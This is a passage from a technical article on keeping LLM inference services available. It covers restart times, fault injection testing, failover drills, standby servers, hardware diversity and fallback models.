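**Restart time** is easier to measure, but it depends heavily on conditions. A restarting inference server has to set up its GPUs and the connections between them, load the weights, prepare its GPU code and reserve memory for the KV cache. Saereesitthipitak and colleagues timed restarts of four models on eight B200 GPUs and found that they took between 80 and 157 seconds when the weights were already in the machine's main memory and the compiled code was available. Most recoveries in their production cluster took longer than 157 seconds.

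Operators should time a cold restart, and also a restart in which all the machines load their weights from the same storage at once. They should measure from the failure to the first correct answer, so that the total includes the time taken to detect the failure.

An average can also hide large differences between outages. On Delta, one uncorrectable memory error kept an H100 node out of service for 19 hours, while another caused only two minutes of downtime. Delta's staff normally let a node's other jobs finish before rebooting it, so the repair time can depend more on those jobs than on the fault.

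In **fault injection**, engineers cause failures on purpose to see how the system responds. NVIDIA's team did this by killing all of an inference server's processes. This tests restarting well, but dead processes are the easiest kind of failure to detect. Making a replica hang or return wrong answers also tests the monitoring.

Testing one layer at a time misses faults that cross between layers. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang et al., 2026) analyzes 72,550 repair tickets that a very large operator collected over four years on one of its AI platforms. In 49% of them, the fault crossed between layers (hardware, firmware, management software and the system that schedules repairs). For example, the firmware might correctly report two faults on a server, but the management software then starts repairing one while the scheduling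 system starts a conflicting repair for the other. Tickets that involved all four layers took an average of 36.5 days to resolve, compared with 5.5 days for a single layer.

The team mapped the routes by which faults could spread and found that the operator's existing tests covered only 20–25% of them. A plan with 384 tests did little better than one with 233, because both tested each layer separately. With its own method, the team chose each new test to cover as many untested routes as possible, and covered them all within 12 rounds. Most of that result comes from simulation, but the team physically tested four routes and confirmed all of them. The platforms were used for training, but inference services have the same layers.

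A **failover drill** tests the whole service. The operator takes one of the two replicas offline, preferably at a busy time, and measures what users experience until it returns. This is the only practical way to check that one replica can carry the load of two. A drill should sometimes take both offline, because a replica may be unable to start unless the other is running, and staff who have only restarted one at a time may not know this.

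### Comparing defences by what they change

In the two-replica example, each defence changes a different part of the calculation.

| Change | Accidental downtime in a year | Availability during the repeated attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.6 hours | 20% |
| Half as many failures | 2.2 hours | 20%, unless the fix removes the attacker's flaw |
| Recovery in half the time | 2.2 hours | 33% |
| Half as many shared causes | 2.4 hours | 20%, unless the replicas no longer share the flaw |
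| A third identical replica | 4.4 hours | 20% |

ByteDance uses readings from its GPUs to predict which ones are about to fail, so it can take them out of service first. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that 80% of the alerts for one type of memory failure were correct. A false alarm reduces capacity, but this usually does less harm than an outage. Meta isolated GPUs that malfunctioned, which helped to reduce faulty computation from the top cause of interruptions in its training job to the fourth. Neither method would protect against malicious requests, so the operator has to patch the flaw they exploit or limit the input.

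Faster recovery helps against accidents and, up to a point, against attacks. Saereesthitipak and colleagues keep a standby inference server on the same GPUs as the active one, sharing its copy of the weights, much as Liu and colleagues did for processes under MPS. When the active server fails, the standby takes over in less than seven seconds. The standby uses 4 to 8 GB of memory on each GPU, under 5% of a B200's memory. The team estimates that standbys would have saved 79% of the GPU-hours its cluster lost to recovery. In the overload test, the standby took over after 5.8 seconds, well before the remaining replica ran out of memory.

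Six-second recoveries would raise availability from 20% to about 91% against the attacker who waits a minute after each restart, but only if a new standby is ready within that minute. Restoring one from a saved copy took 38 seconds, which is fast enough, but starting one normally took 157 seconds, which is too slow. If the attacker waited only one second, the service would be up just 14% of the time. The software also resends interrupted requests to the standby, so the request that crashed the first server would presumably crash the standby too, unless the operator sets such requests aside.

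Standbys of this kind don't help when the GPU itself fails. *ReviveMoE* notes that many of IBM's hardware failures needed repair by the vendor. Operators therefore can't count on a failed machine returning quickly and need spares. *DumpsterCluster* reports keeping 10% extra capacity for this reason.

### Different replicas and a simpler fallback

The most thorough way to reduce shared causes of failure is to make the replicas different, for example by running one on vLLM and the other on SGLang. The operator then has to maintain two systems and investigate cases where they answer the same question differently. Each replica must also be able to carry the full load, or a crash in one will overload the other.

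Using different hardware takes more work. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) describes how Meta added AMD GPUs to a fleet that had used only NVIDIA's. The new GPUs failed in ways Meta had not seen before, including memory faults and incorrect computations that produced no error message. Meta also had to build monitoring to match what it already had for NVIDIA, and change how it managed power. The rate of failed training jobs on the AMD machines has more than halved from its peak and is approaching the rate on the NVIDIA machines, but has not reached it.

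During such a transition, an operator may well have more failures in total but fewer that affect both kinds of hardware. This can be worthwhile for a large company, especially one like Meta that expects to reuse much of the new tooling for later chips. A company with ten GPUs would probably lose more time to its own mistakes than it saved. Using different hardware protects only against flaws in the GPU, its driver and its firmware. A bug in vLLM's scheduler would probably crash vLLM on either brand.

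A cheaper option is a **fallback model**, a smaller, simpler model that answers when the main one cannot. In NVIDIA's tests, the smallest model's weights took up about 8 GB on each of eight GPUs and the largest model's took up 124 GB, so a fallback can need less than a tenth of the main model's memory. If the fallback is available 99% of the time and fails independently of the main model, users in the example would get no answer for only about three minutes a year and a weaker answer for the rest of the 4.6 hours.

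The fallback should share as little as possible with the main service. It can run on different inference software, on a separate machine, with its own copy of the weights on a local disk. Accepting only short text would remove the media decoders and many of the features where flaws have appeared. The load balancer should not send the fallback any request that was running when the main model crashed. The fallback also needs enough capacity for all the users who will arrive at once.

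Whether the fallback's answers count towards availability depends on the task. A customer asking a chatbot about opening hours may not notice the difference. A hospital that uses a model to read scans might prefer an error message to a less accurate result, so the fallback would not reduce its downtime.
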